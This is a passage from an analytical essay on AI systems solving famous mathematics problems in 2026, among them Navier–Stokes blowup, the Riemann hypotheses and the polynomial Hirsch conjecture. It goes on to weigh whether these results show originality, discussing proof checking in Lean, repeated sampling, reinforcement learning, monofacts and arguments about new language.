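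Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up this route only after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, though he does not claim to know how its model found the proof. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters because choosing the route was a large part of solving the problem. Buckmaster argues that nobody would arrive at this route in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. The interpolation view allows for the result if people pointed the model towards the route, since the model would then have extended a known method to a closely related equation. If the model chose the route itself, it made a strategic decision that very few specialists had made, although the basic method was still in the literature.

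On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof's strategy as "one of the expected paths". A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact solution.

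Such a flow can blow up because of a symmetry in the equations. If u(x, t) is a solution, so is λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive λ. A copy at half the size therefore moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. If the first stage takes one second, all the stages together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds, and in that time the speed grows without limit because it doubles at every stage. Specialists knew this symmetry and expected a proof to use it, so this result is impressive mainly for carrying out a plan that people had been unable to complete.

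### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in its usual form, requires only that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new ones. Alexander Dunn, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of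 well-known ideas".

This proof is better evidence of originality than either Navier–Stokes result. Its parts were familiar, but the combination surprised people who had invented some of them, so the training data probably didn't contain a close equivalent of the whole proof. It would count strongly against Chollet's 2025 position if he didn't exempt models that reason or search while they work, as this one presumably did.

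Six weeks later, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis and a generalised version of it. His proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Alpöge also tried to write a version for human readers, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) says that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable.

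According to a very early analysis relayed by Tao, the proof appears to draw on the full strength of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The early analysis fits the second possibility better, but Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas.

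Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same result without using AI, and he shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, specialists can compare it with Claude's proof and see whether Claude took a route that a person had also found.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two corners. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so n − d is 3, which is also its diameter.

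Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Attention then shifted to the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always a large enough limit. OpenAI's model disproved this in a paper released on 24 November 2026.

The paper proves more than it had to. Huiberts points out that, for some polytopes, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial even if each step can jump between any two corners of the same low-dimensional face, instead of following a single edge. She also reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest example in the paper has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could find such a shape by testing one polytope after another, so the model had to find a general argument.

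Part of the idea was already in *Polyhedral graph abstractions and an approach to the Linear Hirsch Conjecture* (2011), which constructed objects that share some properties of polytopes and have diameters that grow faster than any polynomial. That was evidence against the conjecture but not a disproof, because polytopes have to satisfy stricter conditions. Specialists were also divided about whether the conjecture was true, so the model was not confirming a consensus.

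The Lean check establishes that the conjecture is false, but only people who understand the proof can judge how far its method departs from earlier work. Huiberts had not read the proof when she wrote about it, and believed the result because Lean had checked it. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the prompt, the amount of computing or how much its researchers guided the model.

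Mathematicians had already made serious efforts to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in families of sets. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled both conjectures.

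### Many attempts and a reliable check

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a correct proof is always among its possible outputs. That probability is usually tiny, but if one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI used this kind of scale on Navier–Stokes, putting thousands of agents on the problem.

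Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. Lean makes this possible because it checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

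Checking each step separately helps even more, because it lets a model reach proofs that it would almost never write in one go. Suppose a proof has five steps and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. It will get all five right in only 1 of every 10 billion attempts at the whole proof. If a checker confirms each correct step as soon as it appears, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in total.

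Real research is harder than this example, which takes as given what the five steps should accomplish. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it is useful, and a model could prove true statements indefinitely without getting closer to its goal. The model or the people guiding it have to choose which results to pursue.

Zhang and Khattab's argument that familiar steps in a harness can add up to an unfamiliar result also applies here. A system can add each confirmed result to the prompt for its next attempt and so move gradually away from its training data, while the proof checker stops errors from accumulating.

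Success on famous problems can also make these systems seem more reliable than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, mostly with a single prompt. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in that release, a little under a tenth of the total attempted. That is a remarkable number of new results, but it means the model made no publishable progress on most of what it tried.

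### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning also relies on many attempts and automatic checks. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

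An invented example shows how training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model still solves only A, so its average is 50%.

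However, pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. Formal proofs don't have this weakness, since random guessing won't produce a long proof.

The small transformer that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained seemed to gain new abilities from reinforcement learning, and *Select and Improve* found that such gains depended on earlier practice in combining parts. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach a model new skills if it has had the right earlier training, and otherwise only improve the skills it already has.

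The disagreement is also partly about what "can" means. A base model gives every proof some probability, so in a trivial sense it can produce any proof. If that probability is 1 in 10^30, no practical amount of computing will produce the proof, and training that raises the probability to 1 in 1,000 matters as much as adding a new ability. Yue and colleagues' result is most informative about problems that a base model solves within a few hundred attempts, and open problems in mathematics are very unlikely to be among them.

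### Facts that appear only once

Outside mathematics, researchers have begun to study which features of the training data make discoveries more likely. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model's capacity for discovery depends on monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The argument starts with Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method. If a birdwatcher lists 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear only once in the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species that isn't on the list yet. If every species had turned up dozens of times, a new one would be unlikely. In the same way, the share of monofacts (facts that appear only once) in a body of text indicates how much remains unseen.

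Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this idea in 2024 to explain hallucination. They assume that a language model is well calibrated, so that the probability it gives to unseen statements roughly matches how often new facts occur. If nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, the model has to produce falsehoods at about the monofact rate, and discovery is practically impossible.

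Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible. They add a frontier, a small set of unseen statements that existing data make plausible but don't settle. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. If the frontier statements that a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. It makes one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5 and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1.

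They also derive limits on how often a model should make discoveries. If calibration and sampling errors are negligible, the expected rate lies between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ. Here μ is the monofact rate, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, if μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements should be discoveries.

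To test the theory, they trained models from two open-weight families on datasets with different shares of monofacts. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties. In the other, they proposed changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A higher share of monofacts consistently led to more discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated, and the diversity of the training set did not explain it.

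These results support Chollet's claim that generalisation and hallucination have the same source. They also fit his idea of local generalisation, because the discoveries are new entries in fields with a fixed notation and many similar examples. But they complicate the claim that success depends on familiarity, because the models discovered more when a larger share of their facts appeared only once and so were less familiar.

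Mathematics has moved faster than other sciences because its results are easier to check. If a model produces several plausible falsehoods for every discovery, researchers need a way to tell them apart. Lean can check a proof automatically, but a chemist may have to make a material to find out whether it has the predicted properties.

### Ideas that no community would propose

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method of searching for research ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to have. It breaks ideas into small units and trains two models on them. One estimates coherence, which is whether a combination of units would make a viable research direction. The other estimates availability, which is how likely existing groups of researchers are to propose the combination, given their past work. The method then looks for combinations with high coherence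 and low availability.

According to the paper, a language model's ordinary suggestions tend to be coherent but easy for people to think of, while random combinations are hard to think of but incoherent. This fits the interpolation view, since a model that follows its training text should suggest what the people who write such text would suggest. But the method also shows that a system can produce more than a model's most likely suggestions if it deliberately searches for ideas people would overlook.

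The two measures also help distinguish the mathematical results from one another. Blowup in Navier–Stokes was a highly available idea because specialists had already named the routes. The synthesis behind the quasi-Riemann proof was apparently much less available, since it surprised even the people whose techniques it used. But a proposed research direction can be coherent and unusual and still produce no results.

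### Working in a language that people have made

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries that people can't. He thinks they can do so in closed spaces, such as chess, protein folding and mathematical problems, where people have already supplied clean data, a model or fixed rules. He calls such research "hypernormal" science, because scientists already agree on what exists and how it behaves, and lack only the resources to explore it all.

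At the frontier of research, scientists also have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins illustrates this with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but Kepler first had to separate the data from the noise. Collins argues that such decisions require new language, and that language belongs to communities rather than individual brains. A scientist absorbs it by living and working in a group, whereas a language model learns statistically from what such groups have written.

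Barretto reaches a similar conclusion from his idea of language as a map drawn by people. He calls language models "symbol manipulators, not creators of symbols" and warns that relying on them could stifle innovation by keeping thought inside the existing map. He accepts that language limits people's reasoning too, but thinks people can step outside it and test ideas against the world.

The 2026 results are largely consistent with both arguments. People posed all the problems, some more than a century ago, and supplied the definitions. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, and the full Riemann proof appears to rely on theories that mathematicians spent decades building. Uzunoglu and colleagues' materials and DNA sequences are also good examples of hypernormal science.

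But the same results make the arguments much less useful for prediction. Mathematicians had expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts, and they were wrong. If experts can't tell in advance whether a problem needs new language, neither Collins nor Barretto can say which problems will stay out of reach. They can only observe after each success that the existing language was rich enough.

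Mathematics also isn't closed in the way that chess is. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether the field is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Unlike chess players, who can't change the rules, mathematicians regularly invent new objects and decide which questions about them are worth asking. Collins's distinction between closed and open spaces therefore applies within mathematics, and the famous results of 2026 are all on the closed side, because they answer questions that people had already asked.

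Barretto's claim that models don't create symbols is too strong if it covers any new notation, since GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand to keep track of the ARC-AGI games. A narrower claim is worth testing, that models don't create concepts that other people take up. A model would refute it by introducing a definition that mathematicians adopt because it makes other problems easier. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may contain such a definition, but mathematicians will have to understand far more of the proof to find out.
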